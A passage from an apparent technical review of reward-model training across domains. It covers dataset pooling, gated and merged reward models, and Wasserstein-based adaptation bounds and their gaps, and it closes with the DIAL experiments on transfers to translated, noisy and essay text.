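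The distilled model avoided most of this loss. In on-policy distillation, a single student model writes its own judgements and learns to match the probabilities that a specialist assigns to the words it wrote. The student came within a point of the mathematics and code specialists and beat the safety specialist by 2.22 points. One network can therefore hold all three skills, so the pooled model's weaker results probably come more from how it was trained than from its size.

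In an earlier comparison using ordinary preference pairs, *HAF-RM* (Liu, Shen and colleagues, 2024) trained reward models separately on five datasets: Anthropic's helpful and harmless sets, Beaver Safe, Alpaca Human Preferences and votes from Chatbot Arena. It then trained one model on an equal number of pairs from each. Beaver Safe had 47,625 of the roughly 102,000 available pairs and Alpaca Human Preferences only 8,722, so equal sampling kept the largest dataset from dominating.

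The study's method, HAF, keeps the language model's output layer, as Yang and colleagues did, and adds 0.2 times the DPO loss to the usual reward loss. Mistral models with 7 billion parameters, each trained on one of the five datasets, averaged 73.16% under the standard loss, 75.90% under DPO and 76.52% under HAF. The researchers treated these results as an upper bound for models trained on the pooled data.

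HAF had the best overall accuracy on the mixture. Standard training and HAF both stayed closer than DPO to the accuracy they reached when trained on each dataset separately, and DPO lost a lot of accuracy on Chatbot Arena and Anthropic's helpful set. Liu, Shen and colleagues suggest that DPO fits the most prominent features of the pooled data at the expense of the rest. If so, how much pooling reduces accuracy depends partly on the training loss.

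The study doesn't report how many pairs the mixture contained. Its default schedule was 3,200 steps of 16 pairs, or 51,200 pairs. If the pooled run followed this schedule, the model saw about a fifth as many pairs from each dataset as a model trained on that dataset alone. This would bias the comparison against pooling, whereas Visual-ERM's comparison was biased in favour of pooling because its pooled dataset was larger.

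### More domains or more data

Combining datasets usually raises average accuracy. *RewardBench 2* (2025) reports that reward models trained on two preference datasets together did better on average than models trained on either alone, whichever language model they started from. The gain may simply come from having more preference pairs.

Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *WorldPM*, held dataset size fixed when they compared three forums, StackExchange, Reddit and Quora. For each forum, they trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 800,000 pairs of answers with different vote totals. Averaged over the five benchmark scores they published, the StackExchange model reached 71.7%, about nine points higher than the Quora model (62.8%) and the Reddit model (62.3%).

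A model trained only on StackExchange's mathematics board averaged 71.6%, practically the same as the model trained on all of StackExchange, although the benchmarks include general chat and safety. The mathematics model scored 2.5 points higher on RM-Bench, which covers subtle errors and misleading style, and 1.7 points lower on RMB, which covers helpfulness and harmlessness. It learned a widely useful standard from a narrow range of subjects, perhaps because voters on the board reward correct and clear answers. The experiments did not include an 800,000-pair mixture of the three forums, which would have tested the effect of mixing itself.

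For the main experiment, Wang and colleagues used about 15 million StackExchange pairs and models of 1.5 to 72 billion parameters. Because all the data came from one source, the results show what volume can do without any mixing:

- On adversarial tests, where the worse answer is well written but wrong, incomplete or off the topic, the loss fell steadily with more data at every model size.
- On objective tests, such as mathematics, code and factual questions, larger models improved on more of the benchmarks, while smaller ones improved little or not at all.
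- On subjective tests, which record what particular people or AI judges liked, more data and larger models brought no clear improvement.

The researchers attribute the last result partly to style. As training went on, the model became more neutral about features such as length, which some of the subjective tests reward. This resembles the conflict in the tutoring example. More pairs from StackExchange make the model better at applying StackExchange's standard, which doesn't help where people want something else. If a developer's target domain is mostly a matter of taste, a few labels from that domain would probably help more than a much larger pool from elsewhere.

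A reward model can also be trained on a large source domain first, then fine-tuned on the target domain's labels. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned their forum-trained models on human preference datasets of 7,000, 100,000 and 800,000 pairs. Starting from the forum-trained model improved results on many of the important subtasks by more than 5%, and on a few by more than 10% when the human preference dataset was small. Because the target labels come last, the large source cannot outweigh them as it would in a pool.

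### A current pooled recipe

Recent reward models often train on pools in which each source was chosen to cover a particular skill. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *RIGHTDIFF*, assembled about 109,000 preference pairs from four sources:

- Skywork Reward Preference 80K covers chat, safety, mathematics and code.
- HelpSteer3 has human judgements on general, scientific and multilingual tasks.
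- Math-DPO-10K pairs correct steps in mathematical solutions with wrong ones.
- Code-Preference-Pairs sets working programs against copies with deliberate bugs.

RightDiff is another generative reward model. It lists the differences between two responses and marks each as material or immaterial. Length and formatting count as immaterial unless the prompt specifies them. The model then turns the material differences into criteria for that pair, judges the responses on each criterion and picks a winner. Because the criteria depend on the pair, the model does not need one fixed set of priorities for all domains. It does apply the same length rule everywhere, so it would not favour short answers for customers who like them unless they asked for them in the prompt.

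The researchers used only about half of the pool. A larger language model wrote demonstrations of the procedure, and the reward model first learned from 50,000 of them. It then judged each remaining pair eight times. The researchers kept those it got right between two and six times, and used 5,000 of them for reinforcement learning. This selects pairs by difficulty rather than domain, so a domain that is hard for the model may end up with a larger share of the selected pairs.

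The 8-billion-parameter version averaged 81.1% over RewardBench and RM-Bench, the best result in the researchers' comparison, although the proprietary models in it dated from 2024. Pooling gave balanced performance, but the model was the most accurate in only two of the eight categories, and more specialised models beat it in several others. On RM-Bench mathematics, it scored 75.9%, against 86.4% for JudgeLRM, a model trained to reason before judging. The published ablations vary the reinforcement-learning reward but not the data mix, so the contribution of each source is unknown.

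### Giving each domain its own standard

If one score has to serve domains with conflicting standards, the model needs some way of changing its priorities from prompt to prompt. One way is to give it several heads and a gate. ArmoRM, an 8-billion-parameter reward model from 2024, has heads that score different qualities of a response, such as helpfulness, correctness and safety. A small gating network reads the prompt and decides how much each quality counts:

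$$r(x,y) = \sum_k g_k(x)\, s_k(x,y), \qquad g_k(x) \ge 0, \quad \sum_k g_k(x) = 1$$

Here $s_k$ is the score from head $k$ and $g_k$ is its weight. In the tutoring example, one head could have a $w$ of 1.39 and another a $w$ of −1.39. A gate that put all the weight on the right head for each prompt would restore 80% accuracy in both domains. A weight of 0.75 on the right head would be enough, because the combined $w$ would be 0.69 in the right direction, which ranks the answers as the separate model would but with a smaller margin. A gate that cannot distinguish the domains puts half the weight on each head, and the scores cancel as before.

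ArmoRM's benchmark results are strong but uneven. Chen and colleagues list scores of 90.4% on RewardBench, above RightDiff's 86.1%, and 67.7% on RM-Bench, below RightDiff's 76.1%. In Wang and colleagues' comparison, ArmoRM averaged 72.4% over the five benchmark scores, less than a point above the model trained on StackExchange votes. These models differ in training data and underlying language model, so the scores do not show how much the gate contributes.

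A developer can also state the standard in words. *Beyond Rubrics* (Yue, Wu and colleagues, 2026) does this with "evaluation skills" for language models that act as judges. Each skill is a page of instructions for one domain, with a procedure for comparing responses and principles for particular cases. Another language model drafts several versions from about 100 labelled examples, and the version that works best on those examples is kept. The judge's weights don't change, so differences in the amount of training data cannot explain why a skill works in one domain and fails in another.

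For an 8-billion-parameter judge, a skill written for factual questions raised accuracy on RewardBench 2's factuality category from 52.18% to 64.27%. A skill written for the benchmark's "focus" category, which tests whether answers stay on the question, lowered factuality accuracy by a relative 21.29%, to about 41%. Across five chat-related categories, the judge was less accurate than with no skill in 13 of the 20 transfers from one category to another.

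All six transfers among three reasoning categories helped. The skill from RewardBench's reasoning category improved results on RM-Bench mathematics by 32.26%, almost twice as much as the skill written for RM-Bench mathematics itself. The difference between the reasoning and chat categories makes sense if reasoning tasks are all judged on correctness, while priorities differ between chat categories. It also fits the results for mathematics and code in *RM-OPD*.

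Yue and colleagues then wrote one skill for a mixture of general knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and coding. Its instructions had separate branches for different kinds of task, which is roughly how a gate works. The skill helped stronger judges, but judges with 4 and 8 billion parameters did not improve and sometimes got slightly worse. The researchers think the smaller models had trouble following the branches. If so, conditional rules are useful only when the model can work out which one applies, and the same may be true of pooled training.

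### Merging models and training for the worst-off domain

Sometimes a reward model has the right standard but lacks the knowledge to apply it. A model trained on general chat may prefer correct code in principle without being able to spot a bug. DogeRM, a method from 2024, addresses this by merging a reward model with a language model already fine-tuned in the target domain. If both started from the same pretrained model, their weights correspond one to one and can be averaged:

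$$\theta_{\text{merged}} = \lambda\,\theta_{\text{reward}} + (1-\lambda)\,\theta_{\text{domain}}$$

The merged model keeps the reward head and needs no preference labels from the target domain, although choosing $\lambda$ well requires some test data. Results from *RewardBench 2* support the idea that domain knowledge comes largely from the underlying language model. On mathematics, reward models built on a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model outperformed those built on 70-billion-parameter Llama models, and the choice of preference data had no clear effect.

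Merging is less suited to domains with conflicting standards. In the tutoring example, the two separate models have weights of 1.39 and −1.39. Averaging them gives a $w$ of 0, the same useless model that equal pooling produces. Real networks are not linear, but there is no reason to expect an average of opposite preferences to satisfy both groups.

Group-robust preference optimisation, also from 2024, changes the goal of training. Instead of the average loss over all pairs, it minimises the loss of the domain or group that is doing worst:

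$$\min_\theta \; \max_d \; \mathcal{L}_d(\theta)$$

During training, the algorithm raises the weight of groups with a high loss and lowers the weight of the others. It was developed for DPO and similar methods, but its objective can also be used to train a separate reward model. It is most useful when a small domain is judged by the same standard as the larger ones but has had too little weight in training.

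In the tutoring example, the worst-off domain is the customer-service desk, with a loss of 1.14. Minimising the larger of the two losses lowers $w$ from 1.05 to 0, where both losses are 0.69. Accuracy rises from 20% to 50% for the desk and falls from 80% to 50% for the tutoring site. This may be fairer, but neither domain gets a usable model. Noisy labels cause a similar problem. If annotators in one domain choose almost at random, the loss there stays near 0.69 regardless of training, and the algorithm keeps shifting weight towards pairs that provide little information.

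## What theory promises from aligning distributions

A developer who has labelled source pairs but only unlabelled target text can align the embeddings (the network's internal vectors) of the two domains, in the hope that a reward head trained on the source will also work on the target. Several theorems support this hope by showing that, under certain assumptions, the target error is at most the source error plus a distance between the domains. When those assumptions fail, alignment can raise the target error.

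### Optimal transport and the Wasserstein distance

The theory of optimal transport began with a practical problem, how to move goods such as ore from mines to factories as cheaply as possible. In domain adaptation, the ore is probability mass. Each source example holds an equal share of it, each target example must receive an equal share, and moving mass costs its amount times the distance. A transport plan $\gamma$ lists how much mass $\gamma_{ij}$ goes from source point $s_i$ to target point $t_j$. The Wasserstein-1 distance, or W1, is the cost of the cheapest plan:

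$$W_1(S,T) = \min_{\gamma} \sum_{i,j} \gamma_{ij}\, d(s_i, t_j)$$

If two source points lie at 0 and 4 on a line and two target points lie at 1 and 3, sending 0 to 1 and 4 to 3 moves all the mass a distance of 1. Sending 0 to 3 and 4 to 1 moves it a distance of 3, and plans that split the mass have average distances in between. W1 is the smallest average distance, so here it is 1. Both sets have a mean of 2, so comparing their means would miss the difference.

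W1 also has a dual form, which needs no transport plan. A function is $K$-Lipschitz if its value changes by at most $K$ for each unit of distance. W1 equals the largest difference in means that any 1-Lipschitz function can produce between the two domains:

$$W_1(S,T) = \sup_{\lVert f\rVert_L \le 1} \; \mathbb{E}_{S}[f] - \mathbb{E}_{T}[f]$$

In the example, $f(z) = |z-2|$ equals 2 at both source points and 1 at both target points, so its means differ by 1. No 1-Lipschitz function can give a larger difference, because moving mass a distance $d$ changes the function's value by at most $d$. The Kantorovich-Rubinstein theorem guarantees that the two calculations always agree. The source and target means of a $K$-Lipschitz function therefore differ by at most $K$ times W1. The dual form also allows W1 to be estimated during training, using a small network called the critic as $f$.

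A more familiar measure, the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, averages the logarithm of the ratio between two probabilities. It becomes infinite if the first distribution has mass where the second has none. Suppose all the source mass is at 0 and all the target mass is at $t$. The KL divergence is infinite whether $t$ is 0.01 or 100, so it does not show whether the domains are getting closer. W1 is $|t|$, which falls steadily as they approach each other. This difference matters for text in two languages because their embeddings can be well separated before training, as they were in Wu and Choudhury's plots of English and Korean legal advice.

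Shen, Qu and colleagues made a similar argument in *Wasserstein Distance Guided Representation Learning for Domain Adaptation* (2017) against an older method, which trains a classifier to tell source from target and adjusts the embeddings to make it fail. Once the classifier separates the domains perfectly, its gradient almost vanishes and the embeddings stop improving. Over 12 transfers between categories of Amazon reviews, minimising W1 gave an average accuracy of 82.43%, compared with 80.74% for the classifier method and 77.84% without adaptation. But CORAL, which only matches the covariances of the embeddings, reached 82.16%, so the practical advantage of W1 over simpler measures may be small.

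### A bound for reward models

Wu and Choudhury define the error of a reward model in a domain $D$ as the average probability it assigns to the wrong response:

$$\epsilon_D(r) = \mathbb{E}_{D}\big[\sigma\big(r(x,y_{\text{lose}}) - r(x,y_{\text{win}})\big)\big]$$

If the winner scores 1.2 and the loser 0.4, the pair's error is 0.31. Every misranked pair has an error above 0.5, so the share of misranked pairs is at most twice the average error. For example, if the average error is 0.2, accuracy is at least 60%.

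Their theorem states that if the reward model is $K$-Lipschitz, then

$$\epsilon_T(r) \le \epsilon_S(r) + 2K\cdot\tfrac{1}{4}\cdot W_1(\mu_S,\mu_T)$$

where $\mu_S$ and $\mu_T$ are the source and target distributions of prompts with their responses. The proof has four steps:

1. The sigmoid is steepest at zero, where its slope is 1/4. If the difference between two scores changes by $m$, the error on that pair changes by at most $m/4$.
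2. Exchange one pair for another, and suppose each of its two responses, taken together with the prompt, moves by a distance of at most $d$. Each score changes by at most $Kd$, the difference between them by at most $2Kd$, and the error by at most $2K \cdot \tfrac{1}{4} \cdot d$.
3. Hold one response fixed and average the error over its rivals for the same prompt. The result is a function of a single response, $h(x,y)$, and averaging does not make it any steeper.
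4. The error in each domain is the mean of $h$ in that domain. By the dual form, the two means differ by at most $2K \cdot \tfrac{1}{4} \cdot W_1$.

Suppose the source error is 0.10, $K$ is 0.5 and W1 is 0.2. The last term adds 0.05, so the target error is at most 0.15 and the model ranks at least 70% of target pairs correctly, which would be a useful guarantee. If $K$ is 1 and W1 is 2, the last term adds 1. The bound still holds but gives no information about the target error, because an error can't exceed 1.

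Real reward models are probably closer to the empty case. To bring the error on a source pair down to 0.10, a model needs a score difference of about 2.2, which a $K$-Lipschitz model can produce only if the responses are at least $2.2/K$ apart. For the bound to add less than 0.1, W1 must be below $0.2/K$. The distance between the domains would therefore have to be less than about one eleventh of the distance between good and bad responses. English and Korean texts probably do not meet this condition without adaptation.

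Shen and colleagues defend the Lipschitz assumption by pointing out that neural networks consist of Lipschitz parts, and that regularising the weights keeps $K$ from growing too large. This makes it reasonable to assume that $K$ is finite, but not that it is small enough for the bound to be informative. Multiplying the Lipschitz constants of dozens of layers usually gives an enormous number.

### Gaps in the proof

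The theorem assumes that a single true reward decides which response wins in both domains, so it excludes preference shift. If the students and customers in the earlier tutoring example had compared exactly the same answers, W1 would be zero. The reward model fitted to the students, with a weight of 1.39 on length, has an error of 0.32 on their choices. The formula would therefore allow an error of at most 0.32 on the customers' choices, but the actual error is 0.68.

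The averaging in step 3 is a problem even when both domains share the same standard of preference. The proof uses the same function $h$ for both domains, but $h$ depends on which other responses a response is compared with. In practice, one dataset may pair a working program with a copy that has a deliberate bug, while another pairs two comments from the same forum thread.

Suppose a prompt has four answers, A, B, C and D, listed from worst to best. The reward model gives them scores of 0, 2, 1 and 3, so it ranks every pair correctly except B and C. The two domains contain the same four answers but differ in which pairs are compared.

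| Domain | Pairs compared | Error on each pair | Average error | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source | A with C, B with D | 0.27, 0.27 | 0.27 | 100% |
| Target | B with C, A with D | 0.73, 0.05 | 0.39 | 50% |

The distribution of single answers is the same in both domains, so W1 is zero and the formula would allow no increase in error. Yet the error rises by 0.12 and the accuracy halves.

The argument does work if W1 compares whole pairs, each with its winner and loser marked. Let the distance between two pairs be the distance between their losers plus the distance between their winners. Steps 1 and 2 then give

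$$\epsilon_T(r) \le \epsilon_S(r) + \tfrac{K}{4}\, W_1^{\text{pairs}}(S,T)$$

This version also covers preference shift, since swapping the winner and the loser changes the pair's position. However, calculating it requires the target labels, which the developer lacks.

There is also a mismatch between the theorem, which measures distance between inputs, and the training method built on it, which reduces distance between embeddings. Training cannot change the distance between inputs because that distance is fixed by the data. *Barycentric-alignment and reconstruction loss minimization for domain generalization* (2021) makes the same distinction between bounds in data space and its own bound in representation space, which uses a different Wasserstein distance.

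The proof also works with embeddings as the inputs, and $K$ then describes only the reward head. But W1 then depends on the scale of the embeddings. If every embedding becomes ten times smaller and the head's weights become ten times larger, W1 falls by a factor of ten, $K$ rises by the same factor, and every score stays the same. A fall in W1 during training therefore does not by itself show that the bound has become tighter.

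Embeddings can also lose information. *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation* (Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues, 2019) gives the extreme case of a network that maps every input to the same vector. The domains then match perfectly, but no reward head can tell a good response from a bad one. Training on source preferences prevents this collapse for source responses but doesn't directly prevent it for target responses. If the target domain is Korean, for example, the network could still map a good answer and a bad one to the same vector.

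### The joint-error term

General theory deals with these problems by adding a term to the bound. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2009), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, studied classifiers that put examples into two classes. They defined the ideal joint hypothesis $h^*$ as the rule with the lowest combined error on source and target, among all the rules that the learner can choose from. Its combined error is

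$$\lambda = \epsilon_S(h^*) + \epsilon_T(h^*)$$

Leaving out the terms for finite samples, their bound for any rule $h$ is

$$\epsilon_T(h) \le \epsilon_S(h) + \tfrac{1}{2}d(S,T) + \lambda$$

Half of $d(S,T)$ is the largest difference between the domains in how often two of the available rules disagree. The proof compares $h$ with $h^*$. The target error of $h$ is at most the target error of $h^*$ plus the rate at which the two disagree on the target. That rate is at most $\tfrac{1}{2}d(S,T)$ higher than their disagreement rate on the source. On the source, they disagree only where at least one of them is wrong, so their disagreement rate there is at most the sum of their source errors. Combining these inequalities gives the bound.

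The divergence $d$ depends only on unlabelled data, but $\lambda$ depends on the target labels. If $\lambda$ is large, no available rule works well in both domains, and Ben-David and colleagues conclude that we cannot hope to find a good target classifier by training on the source alone. In the tutoring example with identical answers, a rule that agrees with 80% of the students' choices agrees with only 20% of the customers'. Any rule's errors in the two domains add up to 1, so $\lambda$ is 1 and the bound correctly guarantees nothing about the target error.

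Redko, Habrard and Sebban (2016), in *Theoretical Analysis of Domain Adaptation with Optimal Transport*, replaced the divergence with W1 and kept $\lambda$. Shen and colleagues proved a version for $K$-Lipschitz classifiers:

$$\epsilon_T(h) \le \epsilon_S(h) + 2K\,W_1(\mu_S,\mu_T) + \lambda$$

They also assumed that both domains share one labelling function, but their bound still includes $\lambda$ because the learner may have no rule that matches this function in both domains. Wu and Choudhury's bound has the same form, with an extra factor of 1/4 from the sigmoid, but it has no $\lambda$. Omitting it can be valid. *Minimax Statistical Learning with Wasserstein Distances* (2017) gives a bound for Lipschitz hypotheses without any term for how close the best source and target predictors are. But any such bound needs some other assumption about how labels carry over, since unlabelled data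 can't rule out a target in which every label is reversed.

Redko and colleagues also warn against treating W1 and $\lambda$ as independent. The optimal transport plan could send good source examples to bad target examples, or a good and a bad one to the same place. Either would lower W1 but raise $\lambda$. They recommend adding a penalty for sending source examples of different classes to the same target example. For a reward model, this would mean keeping chosen and rejected source responses apart during matching.

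W1 is also difficult to estimate from samples. In the sampling result that Redko and colleagues use, the error shrinks with the square root of the number of examples, but only above a minimum sample size that grows exponentially with the dimension of the data. Wu and Choudhury's embeddings have 2,048 dimensions, so an accuracy of 0.1 would require more than $10^{2050}$ examples, times a constant. This condition is sufficient but not necessary, and real embeddings probably vary in far fewer directions. Still, the theorem doesn't guarantee the accuracy of a W1 estimate based on a few thousand responses.

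### How alignment can raise the target error

A rule that works in both domains can stop working after the domains are perfectly aligned. Zhao and colleagues show this with points on a line. Source points are spread evenly between −1 and 0, and those above −0.5 are good. Target points are spread evenly between 1 and 2, and those below 1.5 are good. Before alignment, the rule "good if between −0.5 and 1.5" is correct for every point in both domains.

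Shifting the source up by 1 and the target down by 1 leaves both domains spread evenly between 0 and 1, so W1 is zero. But the good source points are now in the upper half and the good target points are in the lower half. Every position has opposite labels in the two domains, so any rule's two error rates add up to 1, and a model that learns the source perfectly gets every target point wrong.

An alignment that flips the target as well as shifting it, moving each point $x$ to $2-x$, would have worked. It also spreads the target evenly between 0 and 1, and it puts the good points of both domains in the upper half. Both alignments have a W1 of zero and the same source error, so only target labels or prior knowledge about the domains could show which one is right.

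Wu and Choudhury describe a similar danger in the task of picking the odd one out. In the source, the odd item is a vegetable among fruits, and in the target it is a fruit among vegetables. The model could align the embeddings of fruits and vegetables and do well on the source while learning the rule "not fruit". They suggest using more diverse target data, so that the model has to represent oddness itself instead of particular foods.

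Alignment also causes errors when the domains contain different shares of good responses. Half of the responses in the source pairs are chosen. Suppose only 20% of the target pool is good, perhaps because a weak language model wrote it. Suppose also that a threshold separates chosen from rejected source responses perfectly, and that the embeddings of the two domains match exactly.

Since the embeddings match, half of the target responses must also be above the threshold. In a pool of 100 target responses, 50 are therefore above it, but only 20 of the 100 are good. Even if all 20 are above the threshold, 30 bad responses are too, so at least 30% of the pool is on the wrong side. In the worst case, all 50 responses above the threshold are bad and the 20 good ones are below it, which puts 70% on the wrong side. Better alignment can't reduce the 30% minimum, because the calculation already assumes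 perfect alignment.

Zhao and colleagues prove a general version. If $d_{\text{JS}}$ is the Jensen-Shannon distance, a measure of the difference between two distributions that never exceeds 1, then

$$\epsilon_S + \epsilon_T \ge \tfrac{1}{2}\big(d_{\text{JS}}(\text{labels}) - d_{\text{JS}}(\text{embeddings})\big)^2$$

whenever the labels differ at least as much as the embeddings do. With exact alignment and label shares of 50% and 20%, the formula guarantees a combined error of only about 3.7%, much less than the 30% from the direct count. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that their bound is not necessarily the tightest. Its value is that it holds for any method that aligns embeddings, however the method does so. *Domain Adaptation with Conditional Distribution Matching and Generalized Label Shift* (2020) concludes from this result that aligning embeddings while minimising source error is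 fundamentally flawed when the label shares differ.

Zhao and colleagues also looked for the effect in practice by training networks to recognise handwritten digits and house numbers. They used three datasets in which the ten digits occur in different proportions, and aligned the domains with a classifier of the older kind. In all four transfers they plotted, target accuracy rose quickly for fewer than ten iterations and then gradually declined, while source accuracy kept improving. This fits the theory, though the datasets differ in more than their label proportions. Source accuracy and alignment both look better during the decline, so a developer needs labelled target examples to know when to stop.

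### Why ranking within a prompt may escape

A reward model only has to rank responses to the same prompt correctly, which doesn't require a fixed threshold between good and bad. In the example with 100 target responses, suppose they all answer the same prompt and the 20 good ones have the highest scores. All 1,600 comparisons between a good and a bad response would then be correct, even though 30 bad responses score above the source threshold.

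The shares of better and worse responses may also match more closely across domains than they seem to. If the target data consist of unlabelled pairs, half of the responses are by definition the better one of their pair, even if most are poor in absolute terms. Wu and Choudhury's translated Reddit data have this structure, but their experiment on adapting a reward model during RLHF sampled only one new response for each prompt, so it has no such pairs.

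Neither point guarantees success, because the distributions can align just as exactly when the 20 good responses have the lowest scores. Alignment is more likely to preserve the right order if the original language model already represents good answers similarly in both domains, which is plausible for translations but less so for very different tasks.

Work on ranking suggests that lists are better to align than individual items. *Learning List-Level Domain-Invariant Representations for Ranking* (Xian, Zhuang and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes between the two. Item-level alignment puts each domain's response embeddings into one pool and matches the pools, which discards the information about which responses belong to the same prompt. List-level alignment matches whole lists of embeddings, with one list per prompt. If the lists match, the items match too, but the items can match when the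 lists do not. With the four answers A to D, for example, the items match exactly but the pairs do not.

Xian and colleagues compare lists using a small transformer as the domain classifier. It takes all the embeddings in a list as input and ignores their order, since reordering the candidates does not change the ranking problem. They prove a bound on target ranking quality for list-level alignment and point out that item-level alignment has no comparable justification. Aligning lists also worked better than aligning items in their experiments on ranking text passages and web search results.

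A preference pair is a list of two responses, so the same idea could apply to reward models. Wu and Choudhury's method is item-level because its critic scores each response separately, with chosen and rejected source responses mixed together. A critic that took both responses to a prompt as input could detect the different pairings in the four-answer example. Like other alignment methods, it would still require the domains to share one standard of preference.

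## Experiments that align source and target with a Wasserstein critic

Wu and Choudhury based their training method, DIAL (Domain Invariant Alignment for Language), on the error bound discussed in the previous section. DIAL trains a reward model on labelled source pairs while pulling the embeddings of source and target texts together. They presented it at a 2025 ICLR workshop, with tests on four kinds of transfer.

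### How DIAL works

DIAL starts from Gemma-2b, a language model with 2 billion parameters. Two heads replace the layer that predicts the next token, and both take the same embedding of a prompt and response as input. The reward head is the usual linear layer, and the critic head is a small network. The critic also outputs a single number, but only the difference between its average output on source texts and on target texts matters.

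Each batch contains labelled source pairs and unlabelled target responses. Training repeats these steps:

1. Compute the embeddings of all the source and target responses.
2. Freeze the language model and train the critic to make its average output as high as possible on the source and as low as possible on the target.
3. Freeze the critic and adjust the language model so that the gap between the two averages shrinks.
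4. Compute the Bradley-Terry loss on the source pairs, and adjust both the reward head and the language model to reduce it.

If $c(z)$ is the critic's output for an embedding $z$, the gap is

$$G = \mathbb{E}_{S}[c(z)] - \mathbb{E}_{T}[c(z)]$$

The critic maximises

$$G - \lambda_{\text{gp}}\,\mathbb{E}\big[(\lVert \nabla c(z)\rVert - 1)^2\big]$$

and the language model and reward head minimise

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{BT}} + \lambda\, G$$

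The second term in the critic's objective is the gradient penalty. Without it, the critic could double the gap by doubling its outputs. The penalty keeps the critic's slope close to 1 at the source embeddings, the target embeddings and random points between them, so that the gap approximates the Wasserstein-1 distance.

Suppose each embedding were a single number, with every source text at 0 and every target text at 3. A critic with a slope of −1 outputs 0 on the source and −3 on the target, so the gap is 3, the correct Wasserstein distance. If the language model moves the target texts to 2.9, the gap falls by 0.1.

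DIAL builds directly on two earlier methods. Domain-adversarial neural networks, which Ganin and colleagues introduced in 2015, align the domains with a classifier. Shen and colleagues replaced the classifier with a Wasserstein critic in a method called WDGRL. DIAL applies WDGRL to a language model and uses preference pairs instead of class labels.

### Four kinds of transfer

Wu and Choudhury compared DIAL with a source-only reward model and with two models that add a text loss to the source preference loss. One applies Yang and colleagues' loss to the chosen source responses. The other adapts a 2021 method by Karouzos, Paraskevopoulos and Potamianos, and learns to predict the next token of the unlabelled target text. The oracle in the table was trained on target labels.

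| Transfer | Measure | Source only | With source text loss | With target text loss | DIAL | Oracle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English to Korean, Thai and Chinese | Accuracy | 0.621 | 0.609 | 0.617 | 0.661 | 0.659 |
| Clean to noisy text | Accuracy | 0.671 | 0.653 | 0.647 | 0.703 | 0.727 |
| Ten labelled pairs to the full dataset | Accuracy | 0.845 | 0.748 | 0.733 | 0.920 | 0.999 |
| Argument fragments to essays | Spearman correlation | 0.508 | 0.562 | 0.558 | 0.556 | 0.855 |

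The first two rows are averages over several tests, calculated from rounded accuracies except for the source-only and DIAL figures. DIAL closed the whole gap between the source-only model and the oracle in the translation tests, a little over half of it on noisy text, about half with ten labelled pairs, and about a seventh on essays.

In the translation experiment, the source data were English questions and answers from three Reddit forums, on legal advice, science and simple explanations, with 13,000 to 20,000 training pairs each. DIAL beat the source-only model in eight of the nine combinations of forum and language. The largest gain was on Korean legal advice, from 0.60 to 0.68. The exception was simple explanations in Chinese, where DIAL scored 0.67 and the source-only model matched the oracle at 0.68.

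Accuracy improved by an average of 5.7 points on Korean, 3.7 on Thai and 3.0 on Chinese. Wu and Choudhury suggest that Chinese improved least because Gemma's pretraining data contained more of it. With 1,000 test pairs, each accuracy has a standard error of about 1.5 points, so some of the smaller gains could be due to chance. Eight wins out of nine are more convincing, although the nine results are not independent because the languages share the same three sets of questions.

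DIAL's match with the oracle is less surprising than it sounds, because both learned from the same Reddit votes. For the oracle, those votes were attached to translated text, so its labels contained no extra information about what people prefer. The unlabelled training text was also a translation of the English training data, so nearly every English answer would have had a counterpart with the same meaning in the target domain, and the two domains would have had the same share of good answers. These conditions are close to ideal for alignment. Questions written by Koreans would cover different topics, and many of them might have no natural match.

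**Noisy text.** A larger Gemma model rewrote the Reddit posts in formal, correct English to create the source data, and the originals, with their slang and spelling mistakes, were the target. On legal advice, DIAL raised accuracy from 0.71 to 0.76, one point below the oracle.

Accuracy rose by three points on the forum for simple explanations and by only two on science. The researchers nevertheless report that the gain was smallest on the simple-explanations forum, and they attribute this to the rewritten posts still being fairly informal. That forum did remain furthest from the oracle, at 0.70 against 0.74.

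In one experiment, Wu and Choudhury drew ten labelled pairs from an English translation of CValues as the source and used 130,000 unlabelled examples from the same distribution as the target. This tested DIAL on a shortage of labels rather than a change of domain. Across three different sets of ten pairs, DIAL raised average accuracy from 0.845 to 0.920, but the gain depended on the set. Accuracy rose from 0.862 to 0.965 on the second set and only from 0.820 to 0.852 on the first, a gain smaller than DIAL's standard error of 0.042.

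The source-only model was about 85% accurate with only ten labels, so safe and unsafe answers must have been fairly easy to separate. Alignment can help in such cases by locating the groups in the data. The researchers illustrated this with two interlocking crescents of points, one for each class. When the labelled points covered only part of each crescent, ordinary training drew a boundary through the unlabelled points, while training with alignment drew it through the empty space between the crescents. If good and bad answers did not form separate groups, alignment would have no such gap to find.

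The translations, the rewritten posts and the CValues samples all keep the preference standard fixed by construction, so they provide evidence only about input shift.

The last transfer, from fragments of student arguments (the source) to whole essays (the target), is the hardest and most realistic. The fragments, such as a thesis or a rebuttal, were mostly 10 to 100 words long, and the essays were roughly 200 to 600 words. Human annotators had scored both, and the researchers made preference pairs from texts at neighbouring score levels.

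The experiments measured success by correlating the reward model's scores with the annotators'. Spearman correlation compares the order of the scores, while Pearson correlation measures how closely they follow a straight line. DIAL's Pearson correlation was slightly higher, at 0.577 against 0.567 for both text losses. Its Spearman correlation, which better reflects a reward model's purpose of ranking outputs, was slightly lower than theirs. The differences between the three methods are no larger than the variation between training runs.

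The source text loss, a simple constraint on training that uses no target data, improved the ranking of essays as much as DIAL did. DIAL's gain over the source-only model is therefore weak evidence that aligning the domains helped. All three methods were about 0.3 below the oracle.

Wu and Choudhury think that fragments and essays differ too much for their embeddings to align easily. The scoring standard may also have changed. An essay can contain a good rebuttal and still be badly organised, and a model cannot learn from labels on isolated fragments how much graders care about organisation, even with better alignment. The experiment cannot separate the two explanations because it changed the texts and the scoring task at the same time.

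### How strong the comparisons are

In the first three settings, both text losses did worse than source-only training on average. The source text loss's result is unexpected, because that loss improved accuracy on new datasets in Yang and colleagues' experiments. In the ten-pair test, it may have encouraged the model to memorise ten responses it was repeatedly trained on.

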